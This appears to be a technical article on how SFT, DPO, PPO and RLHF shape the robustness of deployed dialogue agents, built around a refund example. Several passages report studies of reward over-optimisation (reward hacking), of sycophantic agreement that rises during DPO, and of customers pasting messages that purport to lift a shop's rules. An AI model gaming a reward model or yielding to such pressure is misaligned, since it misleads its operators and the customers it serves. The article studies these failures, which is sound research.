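# Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation in deployed dialogue systems: what DPO, PPO and RLHF contribute to robustness

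## The training pipeline and what robustness means in it

A dialogue system, such as a shop's customer-service agent or a general chat assistant, usually starts as a large language model trained to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. Developers then train it further to make it useful in conversation, which they call post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first and teaches the model to reproduce example replies. In preference optimisation, which follows, the model learns from judgements about which of two or more replies is better. The most discussed methods for this later stage are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Recipes vary, but *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the key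 parts of current practice. It is harder to determine what each stage contributes to keeping a system working when customers are confused, pushy or dishonest than to decide the order of the stages.

### A conversation about a refund

A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly names Bush, then continues with executive orders, an internet gambling deadline and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, gives only Bush's name and dates in office.

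Such a model might run the help desk of an online shop. A customer writes that her water bottle has arrived, and that she wants to return it and have the refund sent to a new card instead of the one she paid with. The shop might use the rules from *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The agent must first confirm the customer's identity by email address, or by name and postcode. It must send the refund to the original payment method or an existing gift card, so it cannot grant her request as written. Before changing anything in the database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes.

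In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability based on the conversation so far. Post-training moves probability from some replies to others. It does not install the refund rule as a hard constraint, so a well-trained agent may still occasionally send the money to the wrong card, and whether it does can depend on how the customer asks.

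A demonstration is one good reply to this conversation, perhaps written by an experienced human agent. In it, the agent asks for her email address, explains that the money can go to the original card or to a gift card already on her account, and asks which she wants. SFT raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in that reply. Lambert explains that this gives the model a specific response to learn, whereas preference training also gives it examples of what to avoid.

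Those examples come in preference pairs: two replies to the same conversation, the better one marked "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Suppose the rejected reply is warm and apologetic and promises a refund to the new card, while the chosen reply is drier and correct. Training on enough such pairs should make friendly rule-breaking less likely. But this depends on the labeller's judgement, and someone who has not read the rulebook might well mark the pair the other way round. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that even their trained labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

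Preference training also needs to keep the model from changing too much. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model, usually the SFT model, as the reference model and penalise the policy for differing from it. This KL penalty is named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for it in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A learned reward is accurate only near the kind of replies it was learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. For example, a refund agent might open every message with the same lavish apology because apologies scored well.

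### RLHF, PPO and DPO

RLHF is a procedure in which a team collects human judgements, fits a reward model that can score any reply, and trains the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from the reference model. PPO is an optimiser that can do this final stage of training, moving the policy in limited steps towards replies that scored well. Other optimisers can be used instead. Lambert writes only of "an RL optimizer of choice", and some groups used an older algorithm, REINFORCE. PPO also works with any numerical reward, whether or not it comes from human judgements.

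DPO removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from RLHF's existing objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and showed that the policy's probabilities relative to those of the reference model can serve as the reward. Training then becomes a classification problem on a fixed dataset of preference pairs.

"DPO versus PPO versus RLHF" therefore compares a training method, an optimiser and a whole procedure that often contains that optimiser. A sensible comparison is between DPO and RLHF with PPO, starting from the same SFT model and using the same preference pairs. Even then, the results can differ despite the shared objective, because the policy learns from different replies in each case. RLHF has also become a colloquial name for several overlapping approaches, as Lambert notes, so a reader may learn little about the algorithm from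 a company's statement that it "uses RLHF".

Data are on-policy if the model being trained wrote the replies, and off-policy if they came from people, other models or earlier versions of it. PPO generates new replies throughout training. The current agent answers the refund request, receives a score for that answer and is updated accordingly, so training can address its newest mistakes. The fixed file of pairs used in DPO may contain mistakes that the agent no longer makes. For this reason, *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) classes DPO as off-policy. It classes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as on-policy. GRPO is a relative of PPO that scores several replies to one prompt and compares each with the group's average.

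However, the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe the data, and DPO can use either kind. A team can have the current model write new pairs of replies for DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts these pairs as on-policy, along with pairs from a recent checkpoint (a saved state of the model in training). A human or automatic judge must then compare new replies frequently. This may be worth the extra work, since on-policy DPO outperformed off-policy DPO in the experiments of *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026). A comparison of DPO and PPO that ignores where the replies came from is therefore partly a comparison of datasets.

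### InstructGPT and its successors

The three-step pipeline became the standard with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each, and the team trained a reward model to predict their preferences. They then used PPO to train the SFT model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty for departing from the original SFT model.

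In the main result, labellers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This result was about single replies. Each training episode consisted of one prompt and one scored response, and chat made up only 8.4% of the customer prompts in the reward-model data.

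Later recipes have more steps and far more data. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations and about a million preference pairs, then a short round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check, for example by comparing a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. DeepSeek R1 made that kind of reinforcement learning central to its training. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training specialist models separately and then distilling them into one. Not every recipe has a separate SFT stage. The one in *Thomson* (2026) instead uses DPO, with some supervised training mixed in, as a cheaper preparation for reinforcement learning.

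### What practitioners say each stage does

Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) state a common assumption in the related-work section of their ByteDance paper, *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*. They write that many customer-service deployments run SFT first and alignment or reinforcement learning afterwards. In their description, SFT "teaches core service skills and compliance", while "DPO/PPO/RLHF" and newer variants "further enhance robustness and multi-turn performance".

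The sentence summarises practice, and the work it cites supports it unevenly. Two of the citations are the InstructGPT paper, whose model learned from single replies, and the DPO paper, which tested its method on single-turn dialogue. Three more concern task-oriented dialogue, which is more relevant. Lambert describes a similar division of labour from experience: SFT teaches the format and basic instruction-following, preference training mostly shapes style, and reinforcement learning can make a model easier to chat with or more robust. He adds that the literature does not explain that last effect well. The common account is therefore plausible, but it still needs testing against measurements of each stage.

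### Four kinds of robustness

Testing robustness requires defining it, and the term has several meanings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as robust if its performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase a request. The paper excludes deliberate attacks from this definition and treats rule-breaking as a safety issue. For a deployed dialogue system, it helps to use a broader definition and distinguish four kinds of robustness, since a system can do well on one and badly on another.

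Compliance means obeying the user's instructions, the operator's rules and the safety policy. These can conflict, as when the customer names a card that the shop's rules exclude. One measure of compliance with the operator's rules is pass^k, which Yao and colleagues devised for their benchmark. It is the chance that an agent gets the same task right in all of k independent attempts. To estimate it, they divide the number of ways to pick k trials from the successful ones by the number of ways to pick k from all of them. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^4 of only 0.21. GPT-4o's scores from 2024 are out of date, but they show why the metric is needed. The model solved about 61% of the retail tasks at a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

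Success on the test depends on the final state of the shop's database and on the information the customer received, so an agent that files the return without waiting for her to agree can still pass. The test's inventors acknowledge this gap. Rabanser and colleagues close it by having a language model check each task for violations, and they report the share of tasks without any.

The agent needs resistance to adversarial pressure when the customer claims to be the store manager, pastes in a message that purports to lift the refund rule, or insists for the fifth time. A usable measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that change under an intervention. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, applied it to answers on opinion surveys. In versions of Llama-3.1-8B that showed no clear party leaning after either of two training stages, an override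 during use flipped 58% of answers on average. A low flip rate is good only if the first answer was right, because an agent that wrongly refuses a valid refund and never changes its answer would also have a low flip rate.

Stability over many turns concerns ordinary conversations, without an attacker. The customer gives her order number in one message, mentions the card two messages later and then decides to keep the bottle after all. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that, across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average in multi-turn settings than in single-turn ones. Best-case performance fell only a little. Most of the loss came from a wider gap between a model's best and worst runs, because models that made a mistake early did not recover. Newer models still have this problem. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me!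 How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on clinical questions and found average losses of up to 30% when the answer options were presented over several turns.

Measuring performance with live users requires an A/B test, which randomly assigns real customers to the old system or the new one. Gao and colleagues report the share of sessions that users mark as resolved and the share passed to a human agent. Simulated customers are cheaper, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) documents differences between how they and real people behave on the τ-bench tasks. Resolution rates should be reported with a compliance score, because a system that sent every refund wherever the customer asked would probably resolve many sessions.

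### Measuring a stage against the checkpoint before it

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but preferred it to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model only 73.4% of the time. The comparison with GPT-3 includes the gains from the demonstrations, so the comparison with the SFT model is the one that shows what the reward model and PPO added.

Comparing successive checkpoints can also show which training stage caused a problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks Olmo 3 7B, an open model, through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled at the DPO stage, and the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. Testing only the finished model would not have shown which stage was responsible. Such an increase would make a refund agent less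 resistant to pressure from users, even though it arose in a stage commonly credited with adding robustness.

A difference between a model before and after a training stage still reflects several causes, because the stage brings new data as well as a new algorithm. The data mattered in the Olmo case, where DPO on pairs judged by a GPT model produced less sycophantic agreement than DPO on pairs built by a heuristic. The result also depends on the model the stage starts from. Liu and colleagues point out that each stage inherits the effects of earlier ones, so a single sequence of stages cannot separate them. They therefore trained models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. They trained the models on survey answers from two groups, mixed in known proportions, and measured how far each model exaggerated the mix.

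The order of the training methods mattered. Models trained with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO exaggerated least, while those trained with the same three methods but with DPO last exaggerated strongly. Earlier training also had effects that were not visible in the final answers. Among two-stage models that ended up leaning Republican, the override flipped 2% of answers if the model had leaned that way since its first stage, and 10% if it had started out neutral.

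A fair test of what DPO adds to the refund agent would compare two copies of the same SFT checkpoint, one trained with DPO and the other given about the same amount of further SFT on the chosen replies alone. Without the second copy, the benefit of seeing more good refund conversations is easy to mistake for a benefit of learning from preferences.

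## Fine-tuning on demonstrations

SFT makes the demonstrated replies more probable by reducing a quantity called the loss. For a conversation made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and p is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the demonstration, given everything before it. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the model is trained to produce and 0 for all others. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains an agent to work with images, uses a loss of this form.

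Suppose a demonstration for the refund agent reads "I can send the refund to your original card", and the model is predicting the word "original". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.5, the word adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.01 it would add 4.6, and at 0.99 only 0.01. Each training step raises the score of the demonstrated word in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to that word's own probability. Demonstrated words to which the model gave a low probability therefore have the most influence. The loss doesn't measure how much a word matters to the meaning, so an unusual greeting can affect the model more than the word that determines where the money goes.

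### Which tokens count

Developers normally set the mask to 0 for the customer's messages, the operator's standing instructions and the results of tool calls. The model reads these as context but does not learn to write them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training on prompts wastes effort and can lead the model to memorise them. Training on tool results is worse, because an agent that learns to write the database's answers may invent an order record instead of looking it up. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, warns about this. The agent's reasoning, tool calls and final reply all have a mask of 1.

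Teams differ over whether to train on every reply in a conversation or only the last. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both. The Mellum 2 chat model learned from all the assistant's turns. The reasoning version learned only from the final turn, and the developers cut each conversation at successive turns to get up to five training examples. Reasoning models need this because providers usually delete the reasoning from one turn before the next begins, as *One-Pass to Reason* (2025) explains. Training on a full transcript would show the model text that it will not have in use. Training only on the last turn also helps in customer service, because the model can see a clumsy early reply as context and learn the recovery without learning the mistake.

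### Whose replies to copy

Replies from the shop's own staff cover the questions customers ask and show how experienced people resolve them. But their quality varies, and that matters a great deal. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on two sets of solutions to the same mathematics problems. Training on human-written solutions, which were often short and skipped steps, lowered its score on a mathematics test from 77.8% to 74.8% and on a coding test from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on complete solutions written by a larger model raised the scores to 82.4% and 40.3%.

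A team can also have a model rewrite staff replies, keeping the shop's tone and removing claims the agent could not support. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, tried this for a customer-support agent. The agent trained on rewritten replies addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of test cases, against 80.4% for one trained on filtered conversations generated by GPT-5.5. One possible reason is that removing unsupported claims can leave a reply that no longer answers the question.

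A stronger model is a convenient source of consistent demonstrations, including tool calls, but the strongest available teacher is not always the best. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics answers from either the larger Qwen3-14B or a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had already been through reinforcement learning. Both sources improved its mathematics by similar amounts. On reasoning outside mathematics, answers from the reinforcement-trained copy worked better, and a mixture with 30% from the larger model worked better still. Similarity between teacher and student also mattered in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), where demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reports that copying a teacher's style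 is enough to cause errors on tasks the model had already mastered, even if the teacher is always right.

Filtering usually means generating several replies and keeping those that pass a check. It removes bad examples, but it can also change the mix of cases. Stoianov and colleagues' fine-tuned agent gave a written answer in 60.2% of test cases, compared with 70.9% for its teacher, a drop they attribute to the filtering. In mathematics, strict filtering may also discard useful material. Hou and colleagues improved general reasoning by adding solutions with wrong final answers, perhaps because many of the intermediate steps were right. Their result is a poor guide for refunds, because a conversation that ends with money on the wrong card is an example of the violation itself.

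The number of passes through the data also matters. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over 2,500 long reasoning examples with one pass over 20,000, using the same number of training steps. Eight passes scored higher on most tests, including a science test (59.9% against 46.8%). Eight passes over all 20,000 examples, with larger batches, scored higher still. Long reasoning is hard to fit, though, so short service replies may need less repetition.

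### Refusals and policy cases

A team must also decide how many refusals and rule-bound cases to include. Leaving them out is risky because SFT can erode behaviour that the data do not show. When Ren and colleagues trained models on mathematics alone, the models became more likely to answer harmful requests, especially if the solutions contained long reasoning. The reasoning-trained model made excuses for helping, such as an educational purpose, in 67.3% of its responses to such requests, compared with 6.3% for the base model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical analysis, that SFT on new behaviour alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero and that mixing old examples back in prevents this.

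These results support including some refusals but do not establish what proportion is best. SFT moves the model's refusal rate towards the rate in its data, so if 30% of the demonstrations are refusals and only 3% of real requests call for one, the agent may start refusing valid refunds. Closely matched cases should help more than a larger number of examples. For example, in one demonstration the agent explains why it cannot refund a customer to a new card, and in another it refunds her to a gift card already on her account.

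### What imitation leaves out

SFT has no signal for what not to say. Making "original card" more probable lowers each alternative in proportion to its probability, regardless of how harmful it is, so "new card" falls no faster than a harmless synonym that was equally likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) notes that in reinforcement learning, by contrast, a bad reply can carry a negative weight that pushes probability away from it.

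Small errors can also lead to situations that the data do not cover. During SFT the model always continues a demonstrator's transcript, but in use it continues its own. If the refund agent skips the identity check, the rest of the conversation may be unlike any demonstration, because the staff who wrote the examples always made the check. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 1% of turns while the conversation resembles the demonstrations, and every turn after a mistake is also bad. It will then average about 0.5 bad turns in a 10-turn conversation and about 2 in a 20-turn conversation, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad turns. This is a worst case, since real agents sometimes recover, but it shows why an error rate that looks acceptable on single replies can be too high for long conversations.

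One remedy is to train on the model's own text. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compares ordinary SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model writes its own reply. A slowly updated copy of the model, which is shown the demonstration, then supplies target probabilities for each next token. This trains the model on the states it actually reaches, without requiring a separate, stronger teacher.

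The demonstrator may also know things that the agent cannot. Suppose a member of staff checks the payment system, which the agent cannot access, and writes, "Your refund reached the bank this morning." Fine-tuning still trains the agent to produce that sentence, so it learns to make confident claims about refunds it cannot check, even if every demonstration is true. The problem is common. In the staff replies that Stoianov and colleagues examined, about a quarter of the factual claims lacked full support in the records open to their agent. A team can give the agent access to the missing records, remove the claims, or demonstrate what to do without the records, such as passing the customer to a person.

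### The dispute over memorisation and forgetting

Many researchers believe SFT also has a deeper weakness. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested it with a card game in which a model must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. A second task, street navigation, used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, they compared further SFT with reinforcement learning using PPO, giving each the same amount of computation.

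In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT cut it to 3.4%. In text navigation, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with SFT. The gains from reinforcement learning depended partly on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from an automatic checker. In the card game, the gain was about 0.5 points with one attempt and 6 with ten. These revisions do not explain why SFT made the model so much worse.

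Shenfeld and colleagues studied forgetting, the loss of old abilities while learning a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using SFT and reinforcement learning with dozens of settings for each. They then compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar performance on the new task only by losing more of the old abilities.

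Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to settle on one close to the starting model because it reweights replies the model already gives. SFT moves the model towards the demonstrator's solution, which may be much further away. In a toy experiment with images of digits, KL divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.71 for language models. Distance from the starting model may not be the only factor. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two training runs drifted equally far by a different measure but kept 83% and 95% of earlier performance.

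Shenfeld and colleagues' own results also suggest that SFT's weakness lies in its data. In the toy task, SFT on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training only on correct replies sampled from the current model preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, so negative examples did not matter for forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the model's own correct replies still caused forgetting when they were generated once at the start, but much less when new ones were generated before each pass.

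*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) gave the strongest reply to the memorisation claim. Lin and colleagues suspected that models ignored the rules in the prompt because those rules never changed during training. They tested a fine-tuned model on prompts with new rules but marked its answers by the old ones. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it scored almost as well as on its original task, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but ignored the new rules. They then varied the rules in the training prompts, and in some runs added worked reasoning to the answers. The table gives success rates for their Qwen model.

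| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Sokoban, numbered commands | Card game, original values | Card game, values 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 61% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 78% | 7% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 95% | 86% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 96% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 93% | 80% |

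Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed commands, but the card game with unfamiliar numbers also needed worked reasoning. For the refund agent, this suggests training on several versions of the shop's rules, with replies that follow whichever version is in the prompt. If the agent is trained on only one refund policy, it can learn to reply without using the policy in the prompt.

The amount of data also matters. Hou and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning usually uses several attempts at each question, while SFT uses one correct answer. When they used as many solutions for SFT as for reinforcement learning, about 138,000, SFT generalised about as well, and it did better with a suitable mixture of sources.

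However, these successes do not show that a team can skip reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model that they had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and answers from such a model made up 90% of Hou and colleagues' best mixture. SFT can usefully pass on what a model has learned through reinforcement learning, but someone still has to do that training first.

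Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, changed the loss instead. They multiplied each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, which reduces the influence of very unlikely tokens. Across five mathematics tests, ordinary SFT raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9% to 18.0%, and the modified loss raised it to 31.6%. The change may suit mathematics, where the model has already learned most of what it needs. But a model assigns low probability to text like a shop's unusual refund rule, so the same change might slow down learning the rule.

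Joshi and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons of forgetting used poor settings. In one tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate (the size of each update) and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by 1 point but preserved 9 points of general ability. The test had 97 examples, so 1 point was about one question. They also revisited the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen SFT cause the most forgetting, and found settings that matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting. This contradicts Chen and colleagues, who had tried a lower learning rate and concluded that it could not reach the same performance. Joshi and colleagues' evidence is more persuasive on whether SFT must cause forgetting, because one good setting is enough to show that it need not. SFT is still easy to get wrong, however. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026),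 it reduced general abilities by 33 points on average, and even Joshi and colleagues found SDFT less sensitive to its settings than SFT.

### Preparing a model for the next stage

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT, every run failed because the base model wrote long, rambling replies from which the checker could not extract an answer. Lin and colleagues had the same problem and solved it with only ten steps of SFT. Stronger base models may not need this help, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. But when they started from a checkpoint overtrained with SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under new rules. The KL penalty in the next stage also keeps the policy close to the SFT model, with its faults as well as its strengths.

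Too little SFT causes broken formats and long, wandering replies. Scores on subjects outside the training data may also drop below those of the starting model, then recover with more training. Ren and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-14B-Base, whose instruction-following fell after one pass over the data but ended above its starting level after eight. A team that stopped at the low point would wrongly blame the method. But a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse however long Ren and colleagues trained it.

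With too much SFT, scores fall broadly, even on the training subject, and replies grow longer again. Ren and colleagues produced this by doubling the learning rate, holding it constant and making 16 passes. Memorised rules are harder to spot because performance on familiar prompts can stay high. A simple check for the refund agent, based on Lin and colleagues' test, is to change the prompt so that the shop now allows refunds to a new card and see whether the agent still refuses. Repeating this at several checkpoints would show when the agent stopped following the written policy.

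## Training a reward model and optimising against it with PPO

RLHF adds a comparison between better and worse replies, which SFT lacks, by training a reward model and then optimising against it with PPO. The reward model scores replies in place of people because PPO needs a vast number of scores as it runs. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that collecting human ratings in real time would be too expensive.

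### From comparisons to scores

Labellers rank several of the SFT model's replies to the same conversation, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each reply could appear in as many as eight separate updates. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this overfitting.

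A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the reply that explains the refund rule and 0.4 to the friendly one that breaks it. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that a labeller prefers the first. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's actual choice:

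L = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

The loss is 0.37 if the labeller chose the first reply and 1.17 if the labeller chose the second. Training then moves the two scores in proportion to one minus the probability the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice, so an unlikely label, right or wrong, has more influence than a likely one.

Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so OpenAI shifted its scores to make the labellers' own demonstrations average zero. A typical reward model is also often wrong. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a reward model trained on about 33,000 filtered comparisons picked the better reply in about 70% of test pairs.

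### The KL-penalised objective

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from each reply's score and tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where x is the conversation, y the reply, π the policy, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. If a reply scores 2.0 and its log-probability ratio is 5, the policy is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write it. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 and the reply counts as 1.5. A reply that has become less likely than before gets a small bonus instead. Averaged over the policy's own replies, though, the log ratio equals the KL divergence, which is never negative.

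A penalty of this size still allows large changes. If training found the exact optimum, the probability of each reply would be proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). With β at 0.1, the first refund reply's 0.8 lead in reward would multiply its odds relative to the second by e⁸, or about 3,000. If the reward model had the two scores the wrong way round, the worse reply's odds would rise by the same factor.

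The penalty may also not preserve abilities that the prompts don't exercise. PPO lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed updates on pretraining text into the final training.

### Advantages and clipped updates

The reward arrives only after the last token, but PPO has to adjust the probability of each token. It uses a value model, also called a critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished reply. The advantage measures how much better or worse the outcome is than predicted. In the simplest version, a final reward of 1.5 against a prediction of 0.9 gives an advantage of +0.6, and PPO makes the tokens generated after that prediction more likely. A final reward of 0.4 would give −0.5 and make them less likely.

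Most PPO implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which gives more of the credit or blame to tokens near the point where the prediction changed:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here V(sₜ) is the prediction just before token t, and rₜ is any reward or penalty at that token. The constants γ and λ reduce the weight of later changes. If the prediction is 0.9 just before the agent names a card and 0.2 after it writes "new", that word receives about −0.7 at once. With Fu and colleagues' settings (γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95), a change 50 tokens later counts about 7% as much. In a long reply, PPO therefore depends on the value model's prediction falling soon after a mistake.

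PPO can make several updates from one batch of replies. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them, so PPO tracks the ratio ρₜ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the reply. It then maximises the average of

min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the word "original" has gone from a probability of 20% to 30%, a ratio of 1.5. If its advantage is positive, the formula counts the ratio as 1.2. Raising the probability further would not change the result, so this token gives no further push. With a negative advantage, the push downwards stops once the ratio falls below 0.8.

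The clip applies only to movement in the direction the advantage favours. If other updates have cut the ratio to 0.5 despite a positive advantage, the formula keeps 0.5 and training can still raise the word's probability again. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the original paper, explains that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond the range, though the ratio can still move there.

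The clipped ratio compares the policy with the old policy, which changes with every batch. Ten rounds that each multiply an unlikely word's probability by 1.2 would therefore raise it about sixfold without crossing the limit. The KL penalty always compares the policy with the same SFT model, so it penalises the accumulated change.

### What PPO can add to SFT, and what it costs

Because PPO trains on the current model's own replies, low scores can make mistakes less likely even when they appear in no demonstration, such as promising a refund to a new card. PPO also needs no example answers, and none of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's PPO stage had human labels.

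Despite these advantages, when training episodes are single replies, as in InstructGPT, the model never has to continue a conversation in training that it has already damaged. The reward model is also limited by the information it receives. Without access to the payment system, for example, it can't reliably penalise a false claim that a refund has reached the bank.

PPO usually involves four models: the policy and the value model, which are trained, and the reference model and the reward model, which are frozen. In *T1* (2026), which trains agents to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, the value model has the same architecture and size as the policy. With the common Adam optimiser, training an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 128 gigabytes for its weights, gradients and optimiser data. Training two models of this size and holding two frozen ones takes about 290 gigabytes,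 excluding the memory for the text itself.

PPO also has many settings to tune, including separate learning rates for the two trained models, β, ε, γ, λ and the batch size. Controlled tests by Xu and colleagues, covered in a later section, found that batch size was important. Some newer methods, also covered later, use less memory and computation by dropping the value model.

### Over-optimisation in the 2022 experiments

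Even a perfectly tuned optimiser can make the agent worse, because it maximises the reward model's score rather than people's real preferences. Developers call this reward over-optimisation, and its best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against the proxies. They could then score every policy with the gold model, which training never used directly. They tested PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

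The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold scores:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α and β are fitted numbers, and β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β how quickly they fade. Setting the slope of the PPO curve to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score would peak at about 1.8 when the KL divergence reached 20, and would return to its starting level at a divergence of about 148. A developer watching only the proxy score would not see the peak.

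Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed or reduced the damage. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were little better than chance. For a small proxy, four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one, but one pass over four times as much data helped substantially. The larger of the two policies tested did not over-optimise more than the smaller one.

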